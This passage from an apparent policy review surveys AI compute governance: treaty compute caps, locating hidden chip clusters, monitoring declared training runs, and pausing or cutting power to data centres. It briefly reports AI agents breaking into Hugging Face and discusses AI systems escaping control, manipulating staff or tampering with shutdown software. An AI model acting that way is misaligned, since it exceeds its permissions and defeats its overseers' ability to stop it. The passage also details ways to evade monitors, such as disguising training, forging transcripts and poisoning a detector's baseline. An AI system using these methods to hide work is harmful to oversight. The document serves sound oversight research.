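A government breaking a treaty might be willing to wait longer than a company and so need fewer chips. Inspectors enforcing Aguirre's cap would still be looking for something like a large commercial data center, whereas the chips needed to break the MIRI limit could fit in a handful of server racks.

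The drawback of the higher limits is that a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would still allow runs as large as Grok 4's. Scher and colleagues want their limit well below the level they consider dangerous, partly as a buffer against better algorithms. Miotti and colleagues would also require licenses for clusters faster than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the speed of about 50 H100s at their FP8 peak. Their plan would therefore require finding small clusters too, but missing one would matter less because 50 H100s would need centuries to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

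### Why hidden chips are the weakest point

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three sub-problems. Authorities have to prevent chips at declared sites from being used to break the rules, bring every new chip to a declared site, and find existing chips that are elsewhere. For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a violation could become before the available methods stop working.

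They expect the authorities to keep control of declared sites even if the limit falls. The work would cost more as the rules covered more sites, but if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, they could have the power cut. New chips also look manageable, since governments could halt production at the few factories involved. The search for hidden chips fails first, because as the limit falls, the facilities that matter become smaller and look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to check.

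These judgments are only about technical feasibility. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A factory shutdown that is technically simple could be politically impossible. But political obstacles would hardly make hidden chips easier to find, so their ranking of the three problems is probably right. They also find that the eight proposals they review focus most on declared sites.

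### What public records can account for

Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of the hidden stock on Epoch AI's counts. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound is about the size of the whole Stargate campus in Abilene, but it is very loose because the missing chips are unlikely to be in one place.

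The evidence is weaker than the word "traced" suggests. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, and its headline figures are median estimates from statistical models. For example, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI then uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among particular companies, according to its *Methodology*. This is a good way to estimate who owns the world's compute, but it does not involve physically inspecting chips or checking their serial numbers.

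The figures also appear to be in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. One of Google's newer chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so an inspector counting physical chips would get a different total. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese figure, so some of them are probably listed under other owners, which could make even the 15.7 million partly wrong. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a range that includes Epoch AI's middle estimate.

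Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, either. Epoch AI searched news reports, permits, company documents and satellite images for large sites that the public can identify, and had located facilities holding only 15% of the total. A government that could demand records should do far better. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a regulator could fill in most of a register by writing to them. The rest would be harder to find. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many data centers below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a significant amount of compute.

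### How small a site can be and still be found

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities nobody is trying to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. They base this mainly on a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

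Large sites are easier to spot than small ones, in large part because of their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but need cooling towers or large chillers that would be unusual on a building so small. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 can look ordinary from the outside.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to investigate one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the demand of 100 H100s. Inspectors would also have to rule out other users of electricity. Cryptocurrency mines and factories can draw 10 megawatts around the clock, and millions of ordinary American businesses draw about as much as a site with 100 H100s.

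The four sites missed in Clymer's test are too few to show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the program begins to fail. They also don't show that small sites are undetectable, since intelligence agencies have better images and can combine them with other sources. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this single analysis. They also say inspectors can't fully rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

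Scher and colleagues also conclude that larger sites are easier to find. They think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. Yet their schedule puts every cluster of more than 1,000 chips on the register by day 10. To meet that deadline, authorities would have to rely mostly on sales records and inspections, because satellites would be much less useful for clusters near that size.

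The megawatt boundary also corresponds to more compute each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) reports that chip performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site built three years from now could hold about four times as much compute as one built today. A rule based only on large power connections would therefore miss increasingly powerful clusters.

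For small sites, people may be better sources than satellites. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat ruling out hidden data centers as a separate goal from checking what known sites are doing. They would rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence, supplemented by satellite images. These methods need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Their paper is about uses of thousands of chips for several months. A cluster of 100 chips needs a much smaller staff, so fewer people could report it.

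These detection limits matter more for some treaties than for others. A cluster of roughly 43,000 H100s, enough to break a 10²⁷ FLOP cap in nine months, is well above the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable, but the lower caps could be broken with only 43 or 430. Authorities might still find most clusters that small through sales records and informants, but they would have trouble assuring a suspicious rival that they had found them all.

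### Why the limits have to fall

Even a limit that was easy to enforce at first would become harder to enforce as better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that this amount falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower range of roughly 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study.

Suppose a government decides that models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP are dangerous. If the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of g each year, the number of years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough is:

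Years = log(100) ÷ log(g)

If progress halves the compute needed for a given ability each year, that requirement falls a hundredfold in 6.6 years. With sixfold yearly progress, the same fall takes 2.6 years, and with 60-fold, the top of Barnett's range, it takes just over one. At declared sites, the authorities would have to lower the limit to keep prohibiting the same abilities. Elsewhere, clusters too small to matter when the treaty began could become large enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible if progress continues unchecked, for instance once a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train such a model.

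These rates of algorithmic progress may not apply to small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured improvement depends on the size of the training run, so growing compute budgets may explain progress that earlier work attributed to a steady flow of new ideas. If so, a method that saves a lot of compute in a frontier run may save much less in a run on 100 chips. A government relying on estimates from large models could then expect small clusters to become dangerous sooner than they will. But it would be risky for a treaty to assume slower progress on small clusters when published estimates range from 2-fold to 60-fold a year.

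Changing the number in the treaty is the easier part. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly give models a broad set of tests and lower the limit when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. The panel can't test a more efficient model until someone has trained it, so Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep a substantial safety margin until the tests improve.

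Lowering the limit also requires better detection. If authorities can reliably find only clusters of 10,000 chips or more, reducing the legal limit from 1,000 to 100 does not help them find the smaller clusters they already miss. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that makes training more efficient, and Barnett thinks some such restrictions would be needed for any halt longer than a few months. Governments would then have to check what researchers were working on as well as where the chips were.

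Good tracking of new chips would keep the hidden stock from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a declared site, the authorities only have to find the chips that were missing when the treaty began. Those chips will wear out, but if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a hidden cluster that keeps working for three years could by then train a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start. Waiting for the chips to fail is reasonable only if algorithmic progress is slow. It would also be less safe if a developer could combine several small sites in one training run.

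### What a state host would contribute

State hosting would help most with the part of the register that is already easiest to compile. A government that runs a facility has the delivery records and can count the chips at any time without negotiating access with an owner. It could also order chips for its own sites directly from the factory, leaving fewer resellers and warehouses to check. And it could provide space for small clusters that have to move, which could be valuable because a shortage of suitable buildings might delay consolidation even after the authorities had found the chips.

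Private companies could do most of this too. Nvidia's and Dell's sales records would be just as useful to investigators if cloud companies owned every declared facility, and those facilities could also house the small clusters.

Hosting would do almost nothing to help the government find chips outside its own sites. Even if the law banned large clusters elsewhere, the government would still need informants, sales records and satellite images to find them. If it relied only on its own sites, it would have an excellent inventory of the chips there but would miss those held elsewhere, which are more likely to go undeclared.

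Barnett notes that states may have large numbers of AI chips at sensitive military sites and may refuse to include them in tracking, even though rivals would especially want to know about those chips. Putting the main training facility under government control wouldn't solve this problem.

The best time to concentrate chips is before small owners have bought them. Barnett thinks widespread distribution may be effectively irreversible, whereas a government could still open its hidden facilities later if it had the political will. A public data center or commercial cloud provider that rented chips to universities and small companies could therefore reduce the number of chips that investigators might someday have to find.

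## Monitoring and auditing runs inside a facility

Once a declared run has started, an overseer needs to know whether it matches the declaration and whether other chips at the site are doing undeclared work. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate tasks. They also point out that a company can honestly declare a run that breaks the rules, for instance one that trains on banned biological data. Someone therefore has to check whether the declared run follows the rules, as well as whether the declaration is true.

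### One run from application to audit

Suppose a company applies to carry out the example run at a state-hosted site, using 100,000 H100s for 90 days. The application names the responsible staff and describes the training code, the data, the settings and how often the company will save the weights. The host assigns the servers and checks that the chips in them match the register.

During the run, door records show who entered the server halls, and cameras show whether anyone opened a cabinet, added a cable or removed a disk. Neither reveals anything about the computation. They are useful mainly for protecting the other evidence, because a person has to be in the hall to move a power sensor or connect an unrecorded cable.

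Power meters show how heavily the chips are being used. Sastry and colleagues' estimate for 20,000 H100s implies that this run should draw more than 125 megawatts, before cooling and networking. A much lower reading would suggest that the company was not doing the declared work, and a steady reading after day 90 would mean that the chips were still in use. Network equipment records how much data moves between servers and how much leaves the building. An unexplained outgoing transfer of hundreds of gigabytes could be someone copying the weights.

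The scheduling software that assigns work to servers keeps job logs, which list who submitted each job, which machines it used and for how long. The example run should account for 216 million chip-hours (100,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours). On a campus the size of Stargate Abilene, that run would use a tenth of the chips, and the overseer would need equally good records for the rest.

Developers also save copies of the weights periodically so they can resume training after a crash. An overseer can test one of these copies for dangerous abilities during training, or use several to check how the company trained the model. These copies are the most informative evidence on the site and also the most sensitive, because each one is a working model that a thief could use.

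### Rerunning parts of the training

The idea of auditing a run through its saved weights goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which most later work on monitoring cites. In Shavit's scheme, the firmware on each chip (its built-in control software) interrupts the chip at random moments, on average once every ten days in his example. It copies whatever part of the model's weights is in the chip's memory and calculates a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string that changes completely if the data changes and can't be used to recover the data. The firmware stores the hash where the company cannot change it, and the company keeps the copy. The timing has to be random because otherwise the company could load false weights just before each copy.

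The company also keeps a training transcript of the settings, the data in the order used, and full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Inspectors later pick chips at random, check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering, and read the weight hashes. For each hash, the company must then provide the transcript of the run that produced those weights.

Inspectors rerun short pieces of a training run because repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original. They choose two consecutive saved copies of the model, start from the earlier one, repeat the training in between with the recorded data, and check whether the result is close to the later copy. An exact match is unlikely because small differences in how the hardware carries out the arithmetic add up.

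The company will not want inspectors to read its data or weights, so Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The company first hands over only hashes of its transcript. It later loads the real files inside the cluster, where a program confirms that they match the hashes, reruns the chosen pieces and reports the result.

Detecting forged transcripts remains an unsolved problem. Other researchers had already found ways to fool an earlier rerun test, designed to settle who owned a model. Forgery is easier for a developer hiding a forbidden run, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the run. Shavit suggests requiring the developer to log a hash of its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know what weights the chips will save. He also suggests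 requiring it to generate its starting weights from a public formula, so that it can't pass off the middle of a long run as the beginning of a short one. He left a provably secure method to future work, and two years later Baker and colleagues still listed forged code and data among the open problems.

Another gap is that firmware can't easily distinguish a training run from a weather simulation. Shavit would therefore leave some chips out of the scheme until someone found a reliable way to tell the two workloads apart.

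### How many checks are enough

Random checks work because a cheater doesn't know which records the overseer will pick. If a fraction f of the records is false and the overseer checks s of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^s

With 1% of the records false and 300 checks:

P = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951, or about 95%

The total number of records hardly affects how well a given number of checks works. For the example run, an overseer might have one record per chip per day, or 9 million in all, and 300 checks would work about as well on those as on a list of 100,000.

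The formula assumes that the list is complete, that the overseer draws from it at random after the company can no longer change it, and that checking a false record always exposes it. Real checks are weaker, partly because a chip in Shavit's scheme may take part in a forbidden run without saving any weights. If chips save one copy every ten days on average, about 5% save nothing in a month, which lowers the chance of detection only from 95% to 94%. The chance falls further, to 78%, if the rerun test catches a forged transcript only half the time. Checking records on the list cannot reveal forbidden work that the company left off it.

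Even one percent of the example run is 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the level at which the MIRI draft treaty bans training. If a violation affects only one record in a thousand, 300 checks have a 26% chance of detecting it, and the overseer would need about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

Shavit used a more detailed version of this calculation to estimate how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, for a total somewhat above Epoch AI's count of today's computing capacity. A 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end would require roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the system would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

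### Recognizing training from outside the software

Since 2023, researchers have made more progress on recognizing what a chip is doing than on preventing forged transcripts. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a detector that distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and retrained the detector. In the last round, the evader could study how the previous detector worked. The retrained detector caught 43–87% of the training hidden by disguises from that round that it had not seen. In tests that spread disguised training over several chips, it caught at least 99.6%.

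These readings pass through software, and whoever controls it may be able to fake them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of an H200, a newer Nvidia chip. From five-second recordings, they told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. Training is recognizable mainly by a short dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights. They also tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28–69%. A detector trained on the other disguises caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth, which was the hardest to detect, mixed inference with brief updates to a small part of the model (a method called LoRA). The detector caught it 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% after they added a rule that looked for the dip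 in power.

Both detectors learned from examples of training, so they may miss training disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the supply current during declared work and flagged anything unlike it. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

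The monitor is vulnerable to tampering with the recordings of declared work that set its alarm level. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples in that set, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An overseer would have to watch the company make the recordings and then test the monitor with known training. That test could still mislead, because the corrupted monitor caught training that ran openly on its own.

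At a site with 100,000 chips, a meter on the building's power supply would be much simpler to install than a sensor on every chip. In ordinary large runs, the chips calculate and then exchange results together, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that a meter taking two readings a second could detect this rhythm in at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid runs in 73% of five-minute observations. The meter still detected 87% of such runs within a day, and in a small test the disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result.

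That study used simulated power data, so the percentages may not hold in a real building. Batteries that smooth the load would hide the rhythm, and an operator might legitimately install them to protect the electricity grid. The overseer would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

### How much hidden work a power meter can miss

The overseer of a frontier training site wants to know whether a second run is using the same chips, or whether the declared run is larger than stated. Detecting training isn't enough to answer either question, because the declared run is training too. Kimpson and colleagues accept that their meter would also react to permitted training, and that it would be hard to match a rhythm to a particular run. Kimpson's method of recording declared work might help, but he tried it only with inference and idle chips as the declared work.

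Total energy use is a poor measure of total computation because the energy used per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this energy on an A100, the H100's predecessor. It ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, it doubled when the input numbers were chosen to increase it. A company could therefore run its declared work in the most energy-efficient way, let the overseer assume normal energy use per operation, and use the energy it saved for undeclared work.

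In the worst case, a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. This limit deliberately assumes that the cheater has every advantage at once, but Kimpson and colleagues also built a schedule that hid 41%. The worst case arises when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, which is close to the 40% utilization of the example run.

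The limit falls to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions considered, which include letting the overseer rerun the declared work and measure its energy use. Combining reruns with power meters is therefore much more effective than using either alone. But if 5.9% also applied to the 100,000 H100s of the example run, it would leave room for about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That amount is small enough for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP to be enforceable, but far too large for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

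### Limiting traffic between servers

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical on chips that are only supposed to do inference. Copies of a model exchange much more data during training than when they answer customers, so a cap on traffic between servers should stop most training without disrupting inference.

In July, Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic between servers during AI training and inference for *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026). Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty, supervised the project. The test used two servers with two A100s each, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Averaged over five minutes, traffic was about 1 GB/s during training and about 10 kB/s during inference, a roughly 100,000-fold difference. In later runs with two kinds of language model, training traffic was 2–3 GB/s.

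The proposed data-rate limit was 1 MB/s. Text and video generation stayed well below it, while image generation came close, peaking at about 700 kB/s. Loading a model onto the servers exceeded the limit, so a working system would need an exception for that step, perhaps with the weights passing through a server that the overseer controls.

The researchers also tried to evade their own monitor with DiLoCo, a low-communication training method. The two servers exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the training because each exchange caused a traffic spike of 150–200 MB/s.

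A hard cap would have a different effect from an alarm. Under a 1 MB/s cap, transferring 10 terabytes would take almost four months, but 100 gigabytes would take only about 28 hours, so a patient developer could still finish a small DiLoCo run. Larger models have more data to exchange, and sending a single copy of the largest Llama 3 model's weights would take more than nine days.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin are fairly confident in their conclusions but less so in the details, and they call for tests on realistic hardware. They used small models and four chips, far fewer than a production system uses, and the connections between chips within each server were about 20 times slower than in a proper training cluster. Their tests left out the experiments that take up much of a developer's compute, as well as non-AI work such as weather simulation. The monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, so it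 could miss brief bursts until they set off a separate alarm on hourly traffic. It was also ordinary software running on the developer's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as trivial to fool. The cap would not stop training inside a single server or traffic over a hidden channel.

A state host couldn't apply this 1 MB/s limit to the declared run, because a frontier run needs links about as fast as the ones Meta used for Llama 3, which were 50,000 times faster than that. But the host could put the chips that serve customers in a separate hall with slow links and watch the training hall more closely.

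### Proving a run without revealing it

A network tap copies the data passing between servers, whereas a traffic limit only measures the amount. An overseer could compare the copied data with what the declared run should have sent. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two organizations, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototypes. Companies would object to anyone reading this traffic, which is one reason for interest in zero-knowledge proofs. These let one party prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data in it.

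Until recently, zero-knowledge proofs of training looked infeasible for frontier models. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that they would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes getting around this by proving only small, random parts of the run.

Before training, the company publishes hashes of its model design, its data and its starting weights. The auditor then picks random items from the data, and the company proves that it has carried out one training step on them with the published design. This ties the hashes to a working program. During training, the chips hash selected intermediate results at every step, and taps owned by the auditor hash the traffic between servers. The auditor can later pick any step and demand proof that a few thousand randomly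 chosen numbers in it are correct. The company repeats that step on its own chips to produce the proof, which is about 200 kilobytes.

By the same sampling formula, 4,605 random checks have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the numbers. A proof can also include a running total of the compute used, so a company that passed its declared limit could no longer produce valid proofs.

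Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3 405B, mostly because the chips must do arithmetic in a fixed order so that a repeated step gives exactly the same result. They think a usable prototype is about 36 months away, which may be optimistic given that they list thirteen open problems. Nobody has yet produced the proof the scheme requires for the part of training that computes corrections to the weights, even for a language model with a million weights, and they say that failure there would force them to redesign the scheme. It also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training at several sites, or models that use only some of their weights for each word, as many frontier models do. Ordinary hardware faults might cause between a hundred and a thousand silent errors in a run the size of Llama 3 405B's, and a cheater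 could try to pass off deliberate changes as more of them.

### Waiting for better chips

Chips could in principle report their own activity reliably. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin for error, but the chips would have to run only approved system software and be impossible to modify secretly. Older chips might need replacing, whereas some taps and power sensors could be added to existing chips.

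Estimates of how long the hardware will take vary with what the chip has to do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a way to detect whether the weights in a chip's memory are changing would take less than three years, and rates its feasibility as medium. Checking the precision of the numbers would take less than a year but probably wouldn't work, since developers now train with low-precision numbers too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think custom verification chips would take six to ten years from specification to installation across whole clusters, while the MIRI draft estimates two to five years for tamper-resistant chips. The longer estimate comes from proponents of a rival scheme, but it includes manufacturing, certification and installation, which shorter estimates may leave out.

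### When training looks like inference

Nearly all of these methods depend on training and inference being different activities, but reinforcement learning mixes them. The model produces answers to a set of problems, which is inference. A person or program then scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones.

Inference can account for most of the computation in a training run. Rahman and Tajdari note that calculating corrections to a model's weights takes about twice as much computation as running the model over the same text, so training takes about three times as much per word as inference. If a developer generates ten answers of equal length and trains on the best one, generation uses ten units of computation and training uses three. Inference is then 77% of the total, and an overseer who counted only the weight updates would miss it.

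A classifier can correctly label the chips generating answers for reinforcement learning as doing inference, but that label doesn't help the overseer. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also leave open whether traffic limits would stop reinforcement learning or LoRA. Shavit's proposal to log a hash of the training data before the run doesn't work here, because the model generates the data during the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest recording the random numbers used to generate each answer so that an auditor can reproduce it. They would start with mathematics and programming problems, where a simple program can score the answers.

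Job logs may be more useful here than sensors. If the same host runs the servers that generate a model's answers for training and the servers that update its weights, it can count both toward one declared run. But the answers are text, so a company could generate them at a site that seems to be serving customers and send them to a smaller training cluster elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, and finds no comprehensive plan yet for governing inference compute. Until there is one, a regulator would do better to limit the total compute used to develop a model, including the compute used to generate answers for its own training.

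### Who controls the logs and sensors

These methods require different kinds of access. Custody makes some of that access easier to get, but none of the methods requires the state to own the building.

| Method | Access it needs | What state custody changes |
|---|---|---|
| Door records and cameras | Control of the doors and cameras | The host holds the original records and doesn't depend on the company's copies |
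| Job logs and chip readings | Control of the system software, or tamper-resistant chips | The company can't rewrite them if it is only a tenant |
| Current sensors | Physical access to each monitored chip, and probably staff on site | The host can install the sensors and watch the company record its declared work |
| Building power meter | The supply line, on the chips' side of any batteries | The host already controls the supply |
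| Traffic limits and taps | The network between servers | The host can build them into its own equipment |
| Weight copies and reruns | Sampled chips and a trusted cluster | The host can guard the stored hashes and house the cluster |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Auditor-owned taps | The host can install and guard the taps, but the proof works the same way |

Custody matters most for job logs and chip readings. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant, which controls its own programs but not the operating system or the hardware, from an operator that controls everything. Their results hold for a tenant with today's chips, but for an operator they hold only if chips gain new security features to protect and sign their readings. A company that trains in its own data center is an operator, and training at a state-hosted site instead could make it a tenant.

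An independent cloud company could provide the same separation. The benefit shrinks if the developer insists on installing its own system software, as it might to get the most out of 100,000 chips. The host would then have to rely more on its power meters and network equipment. A single national project would have no such separation.

Much of this monitoring requires physical access to the facility but not ownership of it. Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor needs someone to attach it and probably continuous monitoring on site, and a law could require a private data center to allow both. Shavit would let an owner that didn't want inspectors in the building send the sampled chips to a neutral site, with the storage removed first. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow a weaker version of their scheme in which the company's own network cards sign the traffic records, but they want auditor-owned taps in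 any system that must withstand a well-funded cheater.

A state host could also misuse its position. The staff who guard the servers would be well placed to alter logs or copy a company's weights, and the company would have trouble proving it. If the host sent hashes of the logs to a separate regulator as the logs were created, the regulator could detect later changes. The hashes would not reveal a record that was false from the start, so the regulator would still want at least one sensor that the host doesn't control.

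## Pausing a run or a facility

An overseer who finds something alarming in the logs or test results needs a way to act on it, and most proposals call this a pause. The word covers four different acts:

| Act | Who must act | Speed | How an outsider confirms it | How it is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to start a run | Whoever approves runs | Immediate | By checking that the chips are doing only other, permitted work | Someone approves the run |
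| Stopping a run partway | The developer, or a host that controls the scheduling software | Minutes, once someone has authorized it | Job logs and a change in power use | The developer reloads the last saved weights |
| Powering chips down | The site's operator or, failing that, courts and utilities | Fast if the operator cooperates, slow otherwise | Power meters, thermal images, cameras | The operator restores power and restarts the servers |
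| Keeping chips off for months | The operator and inspectors | As long as it takes to secure the site | Continuous inspection | The overseers release the chips |

OpenAI did the first two in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company stopped some reinforcement learning runs for two weeks and that the largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back certain larger runs for longer. The rest of its business continued, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic was stopping.

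Stopping a training run partway wastes little computation, because the developer loses only the work done since the last save. If the developer saved the example run's weights every hour, an abrupt stop would waste at most 100,000 of the run's 216 million chip-hours, or less than 0.05%.

Refusing to start a run can be politically easier than stopping one. Under the MIRI draft treaty, a medium-sized run needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either side can prevent it by not signing. Once the run starts, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behavior. But because the treaty gives each country a veto over the technical body, a government could block an order to pause its own run.

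### Who may stop a run

Hastings-Woodhouse wants runs to be easy to stop and hard to restart. In her plan for a US government project, any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a run by telling one designated colleague to stop it. Senior staff would take turns in this post and stay away from the model during their turn, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the halt might have an hour to justify it to the compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide when to resume.

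She compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. She recognizes that a saboteur could also trigger a halt, and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request one.

The president could also order an immediate halt. The training site would have no outside network connection, which rules out a remote switch, so the order would go through the same designated colleague. Both routes would therefore fail if this person were unreachable or compromised. Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether there are several independent ways to shut off a data center. Guards who could reach the circuit breakers would provide a second way to cut the power.

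Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that the project pause when a model crosses a risk threshold set in advance. Many existing tests measure abilities far below a catastrophic level, so she proposes harder ones, such as testing whether a model could guide an amateur through designing and deploying a biological weapon. Staff would have to report a model's dangerous abilities well before it reached the threshold for a pause. She thinks the project should also pause if nobody can develop reliable tests in time.

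Even without an alarm, the project would need permission to continue before the main training, before later rounds such as reinforcement learning, before anyone used the model internally, and before it gained access to more systems, data or compute. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Nuclear regulation works in a similar way. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an American rule that reactor designers must show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

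Nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, when she published the plan. She accepts this and concludes that pauses will probably be needed. Applied strictly, her rule could stop the project for years, and the board would face heavy pressure to accept a weaker case. Still, the checkpoints have one big advantage over a kill switch. If the board is divided or slow, the run stays paused instead of continuing until somebody stops it.

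### Cutting the power

If the developer won't pause a run or a facility, the government may have to. Barnett and Scher asked in 2025 whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development the next day could do so. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines one method, cutting a data center's electricity, and finds that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly enough to stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control.

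They treat a power cut as the last of six steps, after monitoring, voluntary disconnection from the network, a shutdown of the model by its developer, a shutdown of the building by its operator, and forced disconnection from the network. If the companies refuse to act, the realistic route is through the courts, which takes time. Cutting the grid connection may not work either, because backup power kept data centers running when they lost grid power in two recent events.

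Colgan and colleagues discuss sites that run finished models, which are smaller, more numerous and less visible than training sites. A training run should be easier to stop. The authorities would probably know where it was. The chips in an ordinary run also have to pool their corrections at every step, so cutting power to one hall would stall the others until engineers rearranged the work. The legal obstacles would be much the same as at sites that run finished models, and so would the backup generators.

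State custody helps most when a run or a facility has to be paused. A government that operates the site does not need a court order to make the operator act, and it controls both the generators and the grid connection. Current plans for private sites rely on the company. DW reports that under a proposed American "kill switch", the company would disable or throttle its own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants staff to pause suspicious behavior by its models within 30 minutes unless they can rule out malice, and that it is working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These measures could be much faster than going to court, but they depend on the company's willingness and on software that a capable model might tamper with.

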